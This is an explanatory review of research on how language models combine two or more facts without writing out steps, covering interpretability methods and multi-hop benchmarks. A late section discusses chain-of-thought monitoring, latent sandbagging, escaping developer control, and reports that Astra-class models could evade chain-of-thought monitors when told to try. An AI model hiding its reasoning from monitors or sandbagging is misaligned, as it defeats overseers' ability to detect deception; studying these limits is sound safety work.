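# Search or retrieval: how language models connect concepts, and how far this resembles human reasoning

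## What would count as search, and what as retrieval?

A large language model is a program that continues text. By training on a very large body of writing, it acquires facts such as who sang a song, who married whom, and how many legs a spider has. Many questions require two such facts. *Hopping Too Late* (Biran, Gottesman and colleagues, 2024) examines how models complete sentences like "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is". A person would complete this one by recalling that John Lennon performed the song and that Yoko Ono was his wife.

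Researchers write each fact as a triplet of a thing, a relation and another thing: (Imagine, performer, John Lennon) and (John Lennon, spouse, Yoko Ono). Lennon is the last item in the first triplet and the first item in the second, but his name isn't in the question. He is the *bridge entity*, and a question that requires joining two facts in this way is a *two-hop question*.

Models can often complete such a sentence immediately, without first writing down Lennon's name. A correct answer is weak evidence about how the model reached it, because at least four different processes could have produced it, and only one of them is a search in the full sense.

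### Four routes to the same answer

A *breadth-first search* treats knowledge as a graph, with concepts as points and relations as the links between them. It starts at "Imagine" and visits everything one link away, including Lennon, the album, the year 1971, the piano and the record label. Then it visits everything one link away from each of those, and so on, until it reaches something that passes a test, here being the spouse of the song's performer. If a path exists, the search will find a shortest one. Most of what it visits has no bearing on the question.

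Shalev, Feder and Goldstein (2024), in *Distributional reasoning in LLMs*, propose a more selective process. Their running example asks for the first letter of a banana's colour. On their account, the model activates yellow, brown and green to different degrees, and each colour then supports its own first letter. *Parallel candidates* like these are possible bridge entities that are active together, each contributing to the answer according to its strength. In the Lennon case, the other candidates would presumably be other singers, each adding a little support for his or her own spouse.

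*Stepwise recall* involves a single candidate. The model recalls Lennon from the question, then recalls Ono from Lennon and the word "spouse". *Direct association* skips the intermediate step, which here is Lennon. Biran and colleagues describe one form of it, in which the model treats "spouse of the performer of" as a single relation and extracts the answer without needing the bridge entity. Shalev and colleagues list a cruder form, in which the words "banana", "color" and "letter" are statistically related to "y", with no intermediate step through "yellow".

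Stepwise recall and direct association are both *heuristic retrieval*, although the first is usually taken as a sign of reasoning and the second as a sign of its absence. In each, a cue brings up the most likely item, and the model does not list alternatives, compare them or turn back after a wrong choice. Stepwise recall does this twice and direct association once, so a model can connect two facts in a genuine sequence of steps without searching. Parallel candidates fall somewhere between retrieval and search. The process holds alternatives, but only those that the cue already makes plausible, and it blends them without testing any.

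The four accounts describe individual answers, not whole models. In *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?*, Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues (2024) expect that a model may combine several pathways in one prediction, from shallow matching of words that often occur together to real multi-hop reasoning.

### What exhaustive search costs

Suppose every concept has 50 links. A search from one concept has 50 paths to consider after one step, 2,500 after two, and 6.25 million after four. If the task supplies both ends, a search can start from each and stop where the two meet. Two steps from each side make 5,000 paths in total, 1,250 times fewer than four steps from one side. Ross Quillian's early computer model of human memory searched outward from two words in much this way.

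These figures count paths, and many paths lead to the same concept. Steyvers and Tenenbaum's *The Large-Scale Structure of Semantic Networks* analysed networks of human word associations and found sparse links, strong local clustering and short average distances between words. Clustering reduces the work for a search that records which concepts it has visited, because many second steps lead back to concepts it has already covered. Short distances increase the work, because a few steps reach a good part of the network. So 6.25 million is an upper figure for four steps, but a realistic search would still visit a large share of everything the system knows, which is a lot of work to find out who John Lennon married.

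### Following a path and finding one

The question about Lennon does not require any of this, because it specifies which relations to follow. "Performer" picks out one of the fifty links from the song, and "spouse" picks out one of the fifty from Lennon. A system that can use those names takes two steps, however many links the song has.

The question "What links Imagine and Yoko Ono?" is the reverse. It gives both ends but not the relations between them, and it may have several good answers of different lengths. Answering it takes *path-finding*, whereas the two-hop question only tests *path-following*. Path-finding is where a search could be worth the computation.

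This distinction limits what many of the best-known experiments can show. Biran and colleagues built a dataset of 82,020 two-hop queries from Wikidata, a public database of facts, and Yang and colleagues built one of 45,595 pairs of one-hop and two-hop prompts from the same source. Both datasets consist of path-following questions, for which stepwise recall is a sensible method. A model that answers them this way might still be able to search when no path is given, but good scores on these questions are not evidence that it can.

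A second distinction is whether the facts are in the model's *weights* or in the prompt. The weights are the billions of numbers fixed by training, and whatever the model knows about Lennon before anyone types a question must be stored in them. Yang and colleagues give the example of a prompt which states that Stevie Wonder's mother is Lula and that Stevie Wonder sang "Superstition", and then asks for the mother of the singer of "Superstition". The model needs only to match the two statements and copy the answer. Without those statements, it must get both facts from its weights. Success in one setting does not establish success in the other, and the two settings favour different mechanisms because of how the models work.

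### What happens in one forward pass

Nearly all current language models are *transformers*. A transformer cuts its input into *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026) notes that one version of Meta's Llama 3.1 splits "Colosseum" into four. Each token becomes a long list of numbers, which a stack of *layers* then revises. This list is the running state at that token, and researchers call it the *residual stream*. According to *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a study of Anthropic's Claude models, the state at the first layer encodes little more than the token itself, while researchers can read the model's prediction for the next token from the state at the last layer.

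Each layer has two parts, attention and a feed-forward layer. Attention copies information between positions, and only from earlier tokens to later ones. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) describes the procedure: the current token has a query, earlier tokens have keys that label what they hold, and the closeness of the match determines how much of an earlier token's content is added to the current state. Feed-forward layers work within one token's state and come closest to a store of facts. *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (2020) found that they act as pattern detectors: a pattern in the state activates a "key", and the layer adds the matching "value" to the state. "Fact lookup" is a fair shorthand for this, but the same study found that each layer combines hundreds of active memories into a weighted sum, so its output is a blend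 rather than a single stored entry. This makes the idea of parallel candidates less exotic than it may seem.

Stepwise recall fits naturally onto these parts. In "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", feed-forward layers at "Imagine" would look up the song's performer, Lennon. Attention would then copy Lennon to the last word, "is", where later feed-forward layers would look up his spouse, Ono. The second lookup has to come after the first because it needs the first one's result.

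One trip through all the layers is a *forward pass*, and it yields one token. The number of layers is fixed, so an easy question gets as many as a hard one. The models that Biran and colleagues examined range from 32 layers, in those with about 7 billion weights, to 80, in the one with 70 billion. A model can't extend a forward pass the way a person can spend longer on a hard question, so difficulty leads to errors instead of extra time. If a model writes out a *chain of thought*, it runs another pass for every token, and once it has written the name "John Lennon", that name can enter the next pass at the bottom layer. In *latent reasoning*, the model doesn't write out its steps, so a long enough chain of them will need more layers than the model has.

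Depth is therefore scarce in a transformer, but breadth is much less limited, because each layer works on all positions at the same time. When a prompt spells out a graph, every point in it has its own position, and a layer could in principle extend the search from many points at once. Researchers have trained small transformers to do roughly this kind of search. When the facts are in the weights, the candidates don't have their own positions, so hundreds or thousands of them would have to share the states of the few tokens in the question. It is hard to see how that many could stay distinct.

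Eberle, McGee and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, tested whether an ordinary language model uses breadth-first search. They gave Llama 3.1, in versions with 8 and 70 billion weights, a prompt that described rooms and the connections between them, and asked whether a path led from the lobby to a goal. They took the two rooms whose states were most alike in each layer as that layer's step. They then compared the sequence of steps with every possible run of a breadth-first search and of a depth-first search, which follows one branch to its end before it tries another. On average, only 18 per cent of the steps fitted a breadth-first order and 24 per cent a depth-first one. Instead, attention shifted gradually towards the correct path. The graph was a tree only two steps deep, and the researchers assumed that each layer's step would appear as one pair of rooms, so they would have missed a search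 that the model carried out in another format. Still, they found no sign of breadth-first search in the setting that favours it most, with the whole map in the prompt.

### Reading the state

Telling the accounts apart requires looking inside the forward pass. The simplest tool for this is the *logit lens*. At the end of a pass, the model multiplies the last layer's state by a fixed matrix, which gives every token in its vocabulary a score, and converts the scores into probabilities. The logit lens applies this final step to an earlier layer's state, which shows how the model would rank the tokens if it stopped there. Lincroft and colleagues describe a philosophy student who tried it on the pattern "man: woman, king: queen, actor: actress, pilot:". The word "steward" ranked high in the middle layers, but the last layer ranked "co" first, presumably as the start of "copilot". Yang and colleagues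 use the lens to measure how strongly a model recalls the bridge entity. They take the state at the end of "the singer of 'Superstition'" and record the log probability that the lens assigns to the first token of "Stevie Wonder". A higher value counts as stronger recall.

The logit lens can miss concepts that a layer encodes, so failing to find a concept with it is poor evidence that the concept is absent. The lens assumes that every layer encodes information in the same way as the last one. In early layers this assumption fails badly enough to make the output unreadable, so *Verbalizable Representations* introduces a corrected version, the Jacobian lens. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) reports a more extensive failure in BLOOM and the smallest OPT model, where the top-ranked token in more than half the layers was often just the input token. Biran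 and colleagues preferred another method, Patchscopes, which inserts a state into a separate prompt and has the model describe in words what the state encodes. It recovered bridge entities from early layers where they were not among the logit lens's top tokens.

Even a clear reading of a model's internal state may pick up information that the model isn't using. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) makes this point about the whole family of lenses, whose findings are correlational. In an experiment reported in *Verbalizable Representations*, researchers showed a Claude model a passage in Spanish, and "Spanish" was readable inside the model whatever the task. They then replaced it internally with "French". The model now answered French when asked which language the passage was in, but it still wrote fluent Spanish when asked to continue the passage.

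### Changing the state

That exchange is an intervention, and the standard intervention is *activation patching*. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) explains the procedure with two prompts that differ only in the landmark, "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in". The researcher runs the Louvre prompt and saves the internal states, then runs the Colosseum prompt, replaces one state with the corresponding saved one, and checks how far the output moves from "Rome" towards "Paris". Repeating this across layers and positions shows where the difference between the two landmarks matters.

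Copying a state from a working run into a spoiled one tests whether that state is *sufficient* to restore the answer, while copying in the other direction tests whether it is *necessary*. The two results can differ. Suppose a model can reach Ono both through Lennon and directly from the song title. If only one route is spoiled, the other still produces the answer, so a researcher who tests only for necessity might conclude that neither route matters. Heimersheim and Nanda describe real cases of this sort, in which backup components take over when the usual ones fail. One study they cite found that the backup made up for about 70 per cent of the loss.

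Patching also detects only what differs between the two prompts, which makes its results on two-hop questions easy to misread. Suppose we take the prompt "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is" and replace the state at the song title with the state from the same sentence about "Thriller". Stepwise recall through the singer and direct association between the title and the mother both predict that the answer will switch to Michael Jackson's mother, because the patch replaces everything that distinguishes the two songs. A stricter test changes only the part of the state that represents the bridge entity. *Verbalizable Representations* does this with the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". Exchanging only the component for "spider" with the one for "ant" changed the top answer from 8 to 6.

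Patching results also depend on choices that seem minor. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) found that changing how the effect is measured, or how the input is corrupted, could lead to a different conclusion about the same model.

### What each account predicts

Whether the bridge entity appears inside the model is the least decisive observation. Breadth-first search, parallel candidates and stepwise recall all require it, and direct association permits it, since a question about "Imagine" may well call up Lennon even if the model doesn't use him to reach the answer. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) sums up earlier work as showing that models often retrieve the bridge entity correctly but then don't use it in the higher layers.

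The order of appearance looks like a better test, because if recall is stepwise, the bridge entity should become readable in an earlier layer than the answer. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Layer-Order Inversion*, checked this with Patchscopes on chains of two to four hops. The order held for two hops. But in four-hop questions put to Llama 3, the final answer became readable at the last token at around layer 4 on average, while the first bridge entity became readable only at around layer 6, at the token that names the subject. Liu and colleagues infer that models recall a broad range of related knowledge early and select from it later. These results make it doubtful that models work through long chains one hop at a time, though the two-hop results are consistent with stepwise recall.

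A more informative test is whether changing the bridge entity changes the answer, since only under direct association should the answer stay the same. Distinguishing the other three accounts requires counting candidates, and correlations can mislead here. Shalev and colleagues observed several intermediate answers active at once, in an order that resembled the order of the final answers, but they did not directly test whether the intermediate answers caused the final ones.

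Combinations of facts that are new to the model provide a purely behavioural test. If the model has learned both facts but the song and the spouse never appeared in the same training text, it cannot answer by directly associating the two. Biran and colleagues applied a milder version of this test by excluding questions that a model could answer from a shortened prompt such as "The spouse of Imagine is", because answering that prompt correctly does not require identifying the performer.

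The four accounts, in their pure forms, predict the following for a two-hop question in a single forward pass. A real model may mix them.

| | Breadth-first search | Parallel candidates | Stepwise recall | Direct association |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does the bridge entity appear? | Yes, among all the other neighbours of the starting concept | Yes, among plausible rivals of the same kind | Yes, and before the answer | Not necessarily; if it does, it plays no part |
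| Does changing it change the answer? | Yes, unless another path leads to the answer | Partly, in proportion to its strength | Yes, the answer follows the new bridge entity | No |
| How many candidates are active at the intermediate stage? | All neighbours: 50 after one step if each concept has 50 links | A few, with unequal strength | One | None |
| Do new combinations of known facts work? | Yes | Yes, unless a rival outweighs the right candidate | Yes, if the second fact is available in the later layers | No, apart from lucky guesses |
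| What happens as the chain gets longer? | The number of candidates multiplies at every step | Each step needs more layers and blurs the candidates further | Each step needs more layers and adds a chance of error | Length matters little in itself; what counts is how often question and answer occur together in training |
| What happens as concepts gain more links? | Difficulty rises steeply | Difficulty rises if the new links add plausible rivals | Little, as long as the question names the relation | Little |

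## How well do models answer two-hop questions without writing out the steps?

In 2022, Ofir Press and colleagues tested OpenAI's GPT-3 family of models on two-hop questions about celebrities and encyclopedic facts. The models consistently failed such questions even when they could answer both halves separately. The researchers called this the *compositionality gap*. *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?* (2025) defines the gap as the proportion of examples in which a model gets both single facts right but their combination wrong. An example counts toward the gap if a model correctly names the performer of "Imagine" and John Lennon's spouse, but can't name the spouse of the performer of "Imagine".

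The same study found that the gap persists in newer models, on tasks as different as naming the capital of the country that contains a given park and translating the opposite of a word into Spanish. The gap has changed less than how researchers regard the questions that models get right. Yang, Kassner and colleagues (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, searched Dolma, a public collection of training text, for the celebrities and answers in Press's dataset. For 7,415 of the 8,693 questions, or 85 per cent, the two appeared together in at least one document. This was true of all 468 questions about the capital of a celebrity's country. One shared document doesn't prove that a model learned the link directly, but it means that a correct answer doesn't prove that the model combined two facts. The original measurement may therefore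 have underestimated the gap.

### Removing the shortcuts

Sohee Yang also led the earlier study of two-hop prompts from Wikidata. For the new study, Yang and colleagues built a dataset meant to contain no direct links between question and answer. Their running example asks which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. The bridge entity is 1984 and the answer is the United States. But a model could answer correctly without recalling 1984, because Johansson is American and her name often appears with "United States", which is also a good guess for the host of many events.

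They began with pairs of relations that people rarely write about together, such as a person's birth year and that year's winner of the Nobel Prize in Literature. They dropped facts with a second, more obvious link between the two ends, which rules out the Johansson example. They also dropped cases where the bridge entity can be guessed from the name, as with "University of Washington". This produced roughly 100,000 candidate questions.

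Yang and colleagues next looked for questions whose *head entity* (the one the question names) might have appeared with the answer in training. Most companies keep their training data private, so the researchers searched six public collections with about 4.8 billion documents instead. They removed every question whose head entity and answer appeared in the same document, under any of their names, which left 7,232 questions.

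Some answers are still easy to guess, so they also applied the shortened-prompt test of Biran and colleagues, asking for instance only about the year in which "the person" was born, and excluded any question that a model still got right. They also excluded responses that listed several candidates or stated the bridge entity before the answer. *Latent composability* is the score on what remains:

latent composability = (questions with both single facts and the two-hop answer right) ÷ (questions with both single facts right)

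If a model knows both facts for 1,000 questions and gets 80 of the two-hop versions right, its latent composability is 8 per cent. The best of the 41 models tested scored about that, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 8.4 per cent and GPT-4o at 7.6 per cent. On a comparison dataset without these precautions, scores averaged about three times as high.

Scores vary greatly with the type of bridge entity. When the bridge entity was a country, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 82.6 per cent and GPT-4o 84.5 per cent. When it was a year, they scored 6.7 and 5.7 per cent. Of the 7,232 questions, 6,975 go through a year and only 166 through a country, so the overall figure almost entirely reflects the year questions, and the high country scores are based on few questions. Yang and colleagues speculate that facts about countries more often appear together, or already combined, in the training data.

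When GPT-4o wrote out a chain of thought, its composability rose from 7.6 to 92.8 per cent, and the type of bridge entity mattered much less. Model size also helped far more when the steps were written out. Without written steps, GPT-4o beat the smaller GPT-4o mini by only 6.7 percentage points, and Gemini 1.5 Pro beat Gemini 1.5 Flash by 2.4. There were almost no questions that a model could answer immediately but not with the steps written out.

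A few of the latent successes are hard to attribute to guessing or to having seen the head entity and the answer together. The developers of OLMo 7B, a small open model, published its training text in the order the model saw it, so Yang and colleagues could confirm that the two had never appeared in the same training sequence. They found 110 questions for which OLMo got both single facts right at some point in training and was unlikely to be guessing. It answered 13 of the two-hop versions correctly at some point, and in 12 of these it had learned the single facts first. Ordinary training can therefore produce composition, but in this model it did so for only about one question in eight.

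### Chains of unrelated facts

In January 2026, Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher who had tested models on mathematics in *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats*, tested them on chains of facts. He linked the facts through arbitrary numbers to avoid shortcuts. For example, one question asks which element's atomic number equals the age at which Nikola Tesla died. The answer is radon, element 86, because Tesla died at 86. There is little reason for anyone to write about Tesla and radon together.

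Every chain starts with a question whose answer is a whole number: an element's atomic number, someone's age at death, the number of seats a US state has in the House of Representatives or in its own legislature, or a piece of trivia. A template then uses that number, X, in another question, such as which state was the Xth to join the union, which element has atomic number X, or who won a certain Nobel Prize, acting Oscar or Miss America title in the year 1900 + X. Further templates ask for the state's motto, flower or number of counties, or for the winner's year or day of birth. Some of those answers are also numbers, so the chain can continue. For example, one three-hop question asks for the flower of the state whose position in the order of joining the union equals Alexander Pushkin's age at death. Pushkin died at 37, the 37th state was Nebraska, and its flower is the goldenrod.

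Each template has many possible answers, so always giving the most common one would score below 5 per cent. To check that the questions were answerable, Greenblatt tested Claude Opus 4.5, which got 99.7 per cent of the single facts right and 96.8 per cent of the full questions when it could reason in writing. The check covers only Opus 4.5, so older models may have scored low partly because they didn't know some of the facts. His scores are percentages of all questions, whereas latent composability counts only those for which the model knows both facts.

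| Model | Two hops | Two hops, no filler | Three hops | Three hops, no filler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 60% | 46% | 34% | 18% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 31% | 17% | 7% | 5% |
| GPT-4 | 9.7% | – | 3.9% | – |

"Filler" is meaningless text placed after the question, here the numbers from 1 to 300. GPT-4's figures are its best scores across three conditions: filler, repeated questions, or neither. Its three-hop score is no better than guessing. Opus 4 did better than its successor, Opus 4.5.

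On four-hop questions, every model scored at or near chance. If Gemini's accuracy had fallen by the same proportion from three hops to four as it did from two to three, it would still have got nearly 20 per cent right. The actual fall was steeper, as one would expect if the model ran out of layers, but four-hop questions also combine the templates differently, which may make them harder in other ways.

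The percentages depend on which facts the questions use. When Greenblatt kept only two-hop questions with facts he considered more familiar, Opus 4's score rose from 31 to 52 per cent, but Gemini's fell from 60 to 53. He had also tried to avoid phrases that a model could immediately convert into a name. For example, "17th US president" is such a common description of Andrew Johnson that a question about that president's birthday is closer to one hop than two.

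The Gemini figures are uncertain because users can't switch off Gemini 3 Pro's reasoning. Greenblatt wrote the start of each answer for the model to continue, and marked a response wrong if it came back with any reasoning. The scores would be too high if the company that relayed the requests failed to return some reasoning, but he put the chance of a large overestimate at a little under 10 per cent. He had limited responses to 20 tokens, which leaves little room for hidden steps, and raising the limit made no substantial difference. Gemini also scored at chance on four-hop questions, which would be surprising if it were using hidden reasoning. The unusual set-up might also have lowered its scores.

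### More room, but no more layers

Adding filler raised Opus 4's score on two-hop questions from 17 to 31 per cent and Gemini's score on three-hop questions from 18 to 34 per cent. Repeating the question several times helped about as much.

The filler is part of the prompt, so the model still has only one forward pass before it answers, and it writes no intermediate step. The filler adds positions, each with its own running state, that later tokens can draw on. It doesn't add layers, so the longest possible sequence of steps stays the same. Filler may allow the model to try the same retrieval at several positions, but we can't tell from scores alone what happens at those positions.

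The content of the filler seems to matter little. In his earlier tests, Greenblatt gave Opus 4.5 a set of 907 mostly easy competition problems and required an immediate answer. Counting to 300 raised its score from 45 to 51 per cent, 300 words of dummy Latin had the same effect, and rows of dots raised it to 50. Previous studies had found no benefit in models released before 2024. Claude Opus 3 was the first model that Greenblatt found to improve measurably. But on computer-generated arithmetic, filler cut Gemini 3 Pro's score from 53 to 32 per cent, while repeating the problem instead raised it to 68.

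### Adding facts and chaining them

In January 2023, the AI researcher Leo Gao predicted that models would keep struggling to combine facts without a chain of thought, and he proposed two test questions. The easier one asks for the sum of uranium's atomic number and the age at which the mathematician Leonhard Euler died, which is 92 + 76 = 168. Three years later, Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro each got it right in all 128 attempts. The harder one asks which element's atomic number equals Euler's age at death plus the number of faces on a cube. The answer is lead, with atomic number 82. Gemini got this right 80 per cent of the time with filler and 20 per cent without, while Opus 4 and Opus 4.5 failed every time.

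Greenblatt built larger sets of both kinds. When models only had to add two recalled numbers, Opus 4.5 scored 85.7 per cent and Gemini 89.0 per cent. When they had to turn the sum into the name of an element, the scores dropped to 7.3 and 36.0 per cent. Looking up an element by its number is easy on its own, but hard when the model must first work out the number in the same pass.

This fits the architecture, since a model can recall the two numbers at the same time, at different positions, and then add them, but it must do the lookups in a chain one after another. Greenblatt found that models were better at adding N facts than at following N hops, though by less than he had predicted. Part of the difference may be that a small error leaves a sum nearly right, while an atomic number that is off by one gives a different element. On sums of six recalled facts, about three-quarters of Gemini's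 answers were within 10 of the right total, and half of those totals were above 288.

### When the facts are in the prompt

*ImplicitHop* (Detkov, Karish and colleagues, 2026) compares how well models connect facts stored in their weights with how well they connect facts given in the prompt. It uses chains of one to six facts from Wikidata, with questions such as the birth year of the director of *Jaws*. In one condition, the models answered from memory and were tested only on chains whose individual facts they knew. In the other, the prompt stated the facts but replaced every name with an invented one, so that memory could not help. The prompt also included 16 decoy chains with the same relations.

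When the facts were in the prompt, DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron models answered every two-hop question correctly without writing out their reasoning. When the models had to recall the facts from memory, they answered between 37 and 64 per cent correctly. At four hops and beyond, memory scores were 12 per cent or lower. With the facts in the prompt, Kimi answered 81 per cent of four-hop questions correctly, but only 29 per cent at six hops. The two-hop memory scores may overstate how well the models combine facts. Detkov and colleagues removed chains whose ends have a direct link in Wikidata, but they did not search training text for the two ends together, as Yang and colleagues had done.

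Greenblatt got a similar result with lookup tables. He gave Opus 4.5 a table for every hop, such as a list of each year's winner of the Nobel Prize in Physics. When he repeated the problem and the tables, the model answered all the two-hop and three-hop questions correctly and more than 75 per cent of the four-hop ones. He notes that this is simple string matching and requires no knowledge.

*Physics of Language Models* (Allen-Zhu, 2025) reports much lower scores than these near-perfect ones. Allen-Zhu trained 64 models from scratch, with between 1.3 and 8 billion weights, nearly all of them on a trillion tokens of text. His two-hop test gives the birth years of three people, matches three other people to them by shared birth year, and asks when one of the second three was born. The input is seven sentences long, or about 100 tokens. Guessing among the three years would score 33.3 per cent.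 The transformers with 8 billion weights reached about 50 per cent, and every other configuration stayed within five points of guessing. With 500 tokens of unrelated text among the statements, even the 8-billion-weight transformers lost most of their advantage over guessing. Without the added text, the models scored at least 99 per cent when the prompt gave the person's birth year directly, so they could read the facts.

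Training is probably the main reason why these results differ so much. Allen-Zhu tested models straight after *pretraining*, the initial phase in which a model learns to predict ordinary text, which may seldom require following a link and then retrieving a value. Opus 4.5 is a commercial model that its developers trained much further. In Allen-Zhu's earlier work with artificial training data, a transformer with fewer than 100 million weights quickly became near-perfect at a multi-hop retrieval task when its training included examples throughout. That transformer had small extra connections between neighbouring tokens, but models trained on ordinary text still failed with the same connections. So a transformer can represent the solution, but the larger models' training did too little to encourage it.

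The set-up also made Greenblatt's test easier. A model can attend only to earlier text, so if a table comes before the question, the model can't identify the relevant row as it reads the table. If the prompt repeats everything, the model can use the question when it reads the second copy. Allen-Zhu stated the facts once and put the question last. The two tests also use different kinds of links. Allen-Zhu's "born in the same year as" leads to another person, whose year the model must then retrieve, while each of Greenblatt's tables gives the next item directly.

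Even the models in *ImplicitHop* can fail when the facts are in the prompt. Detkov and colleagues also listed the links of a random graph with 50 to 60 points and asked for any point exactly two links from a given start. DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron could name a direct neighbour almost every time, but a point two links away only 9 to 40 per cent of the time. With an average of three links per point, a random pick would be right roughly one time in seven, so the weakest result is no better than guessing. The Wikidata questions specify which relation to follow at each step, whereas in the graph task the model has to find a route itself and rule out points that also have a shorter one.

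### Later models

The largest reported jump comes from an informal test in September 2026. Rohan Subramani wrote 24 prompts, most of them multi-hop questions, and ran each at least 20 times on two OpenAI models, GPT-5.6 Sol and its successor GPT-6 Astra. He told the models to answer immediately, and OpenAI's interface showed no reasoning tokens for any response. Astra did at least as well as Sol on every prompt.

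In one group of questions, Astra's accuracy fell as steps were added. The shortest version requires the model to recall which inventor gave his name to Belgrade's airport, count the letters in his surname and name the element with that atomic number. Astra was right every time and Sol 30 per cent of the time. When the question described Belgrade only as the capital farthest down the Danube, Astra scored 70 per cent and Sol zero. Astra scored 62 per cent when the question also described the Danube as the longest river through Ulm, and 20 per cent when it described Ulm as Albert Einstein's birthplace. One extra step lowered Astra's score by 8 points and another by 42, so the number of hops is at best a rough guide to difficulty.

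Subramani estimates that Astra can manage four or five hops when some of the facts are fairly rare, and Sol two or three. He calls the study unsystematic and warns that the hop counts in his charts may be off by one. He also ran none of the checks for shortcuts that Yang and colleagues used, and he acknowledges that Astra may skip steps on some questions. Still, he wrote many of the questions himself, so Astra is unlikely to have seen the answers in training, and he gave both models the same prompts.

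Subramani suspects that Astra's architecture explains the difference. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI used a *looped transformer*, which runs the same layers more than once on its own output. Looping increases the number of steps a model can take in sequence without writing anything down. But *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* quotes Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI as saying that this number is not substantially larger for Astra than for GPT-4. Subramani hypothesizes that looping helps instead by giving the model several chances to retrieve facts stored in its early layers. Looping also carries forward much more information than a single written token could. His test can't confirm this hypothesis, since Astra and Sol may differ in many other ways.

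### What this means for reading a model's reasoning

Some safety methods have a person or another model check a model's chain of thought for signs of deception or sabotage. This works only if the model has to write down the reasoning that matters. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) argues that if models struggle to connect even the two facts in a two-hop question without writing out the steps, this is evidence that the far more complex reasoning behind serious harm may also have to be written out.

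Recent scores weaken that argument, because the failures of older models no longer look like a fixed limit. But the scores fall well short of showing that a model could work out a plan in a single pass, since the questions name every relation to follow, whereas a planner has to find the steps. Subramani also estimates that the questions Astra often fails would take a person who knew the facts less than two minutes. He guesses that simple *sandbagging* (deliberately doing badly on a test) takes at most about three hops and that escaping from a developer's control would take a great many, though nobody has measured either number.

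Low scores on chains of unrelated facts are only weakly reassuring. An AI agent working through a company's files has many of the relevant facts in its prompt. When the facts were in the prompt, the models that Detkov and colleagues tested correctly answered at least 94 per cent of three-hop questions. Greenblatt expects the best opportunities for sabotage to come when the information is not in the prompt, but he also expects the relevant facts to be much more closely associated than those in his questions, which should make them easier to connect.

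Testing models without filler text can also underestimate their two-hop ability. Opus 4 scored little more than half as high without filler as with it. Greenblatt considers the scores with filler more representative of the risk, because a model in use usually has plenty of text around it, and harmless text can give it room to compute.

If a task needs more steps than a model can take latently, the model has to write some of its reasoning down, where an overseer can read it, though what it writes may misrepresent how it reasoned. OpenAI reports that Astra-class models could evade its chain-of-thought monitors under adversarial conditions, a finding based largely on tests in which OpenAI told the models to try. The safety experts Fortune interviewed about the looped architecture worried less about Astra itself than that other companies would adopt looping and extend it until models no longer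 needed to write out their reasoning.

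## Does the intermediate concept appear inside the model, and is it used?

When a model correctly completes "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is" with "Lula", researchers can't tell from the output alone whether it used the intermediate concept, Stevie Wonder. If they can read his name in the model's internal state, they know that the model represents this bridge entity, but they need to intervene on that representation to find out whether the answer depends on it.

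Yang and colleagues attempted both in the first of their two studies, using the versions of Meta's Llama 2 with 7, 13 and 70 billion weights. Their dataset, TwoHopFact, contains 45,595 prompts covering 52 combinations of relations, such as the mother of a song's singer or the president of the country with a given anthem.

### Measuring recall

Yang and colleagues call their logit-lens measure of the bridge entity the *entity recall score*. As a formula:

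recall score at layer l = log softmax(LayerNorm(xₗ) W) for the token "Stevie"

Here xₗ is the state that layer l produces at the last token of "the singer of 'Superstition'". LayerNorm rescales this state, the model's final matrix W converts it into scores, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities.

The score means little by itself, so Yang and colleagues compared each prompt with a similar one that points to somebody else. They changed either the song, to "Thriller", or the relation, to "a plagiarist of 'Superstition'". Changing the relation is the harder test, because a model that only associates the title with Stevie Wonder would score about the same on both prompts. By chance, the original prompt would score higher half the time.

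The original prompt scored higher than the version with a different song in 71 per cent of cases in the smallest model and 78 per cent in the largest, at the best layer of each. The figures were 63 and 76 per cent for the version with a different relation. The 71 per cent comes from the last layer, where the score is simply the probability that "Stevie" is the next word. The bridge entity was therefore easiest to read in the smallest model at a point where no later layer could use it to produce the answer.

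For the second hop, the researchers intervened. They compared the model's predictions for the two-hop prompt with its predictions for "The mother of Stevie Wonder is". The *consistency score* measures how alike the two sets of probabilities, p₂ and p₁, are:

consistency = −½ H(p₂, p₁) − ½ H(p₁, p₂)

H is the cross-entropy, which is large when something likely under one set of probabilities is unlikely under the other. The score works even if the model gives the wrong name for Wonder's mother, as long as it gives the same name both times. Yang and colleagues then calculated which small change to the state would raise the recall score fastest, and whether a change in that direction would also raise consistency.

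It did so in 64, 65 and 61 per cent of cases in the three models, from smallest to largest, compared with 50 per cent expected by chance. A tenfold increase in size therefore improved recall of the bridge entity but did not improve its use on this measure. Yang and colleagues suggest that this could be why Press's compositionality gap did not shrink as models grew.

In the smallest model, both tests succeeded on the same prompt in up to 46 per cent of cases, against 25 per cent by chance. But two independent tests that succeed 71 and 64 per cent of the time would both succeed in about 45 per cent of cases, so the joint figure doesn't establish that the model uses Wonder on the same prompts where it recalls him. Results also varied widely by type of question. For questions about the national anthem of a country led by a named president, both tests succeeded in 66 to 82 per cent of cases, depending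 on the model and the comparison.

Yang and colleagues recorded the direction of the change in consistency after the intervention but not its size, so a success may mean that Lula became only slightly more likely. But they tracked one layer at a time and may have missed effects spread over several layers. Their percentages are therefore hard to convert into the share of questions that models answer using the bridge entity.

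### One question, two lookups

Biran and colleagues examined a model's internal states, layer by layer, at two positions. In "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", these are the end of the song title, where there is enough text to identify Lennon, and the final "is", where the model has to produce Ono. They compared questions that a model answered correctly with questions that it got wrong even though it could recall both facts separately. They used Patchscopes to find the first layer at which the state at the title yielded the bridge entity (Lennon) and the first layer at which the state at "is" yielded the answer (Ono).

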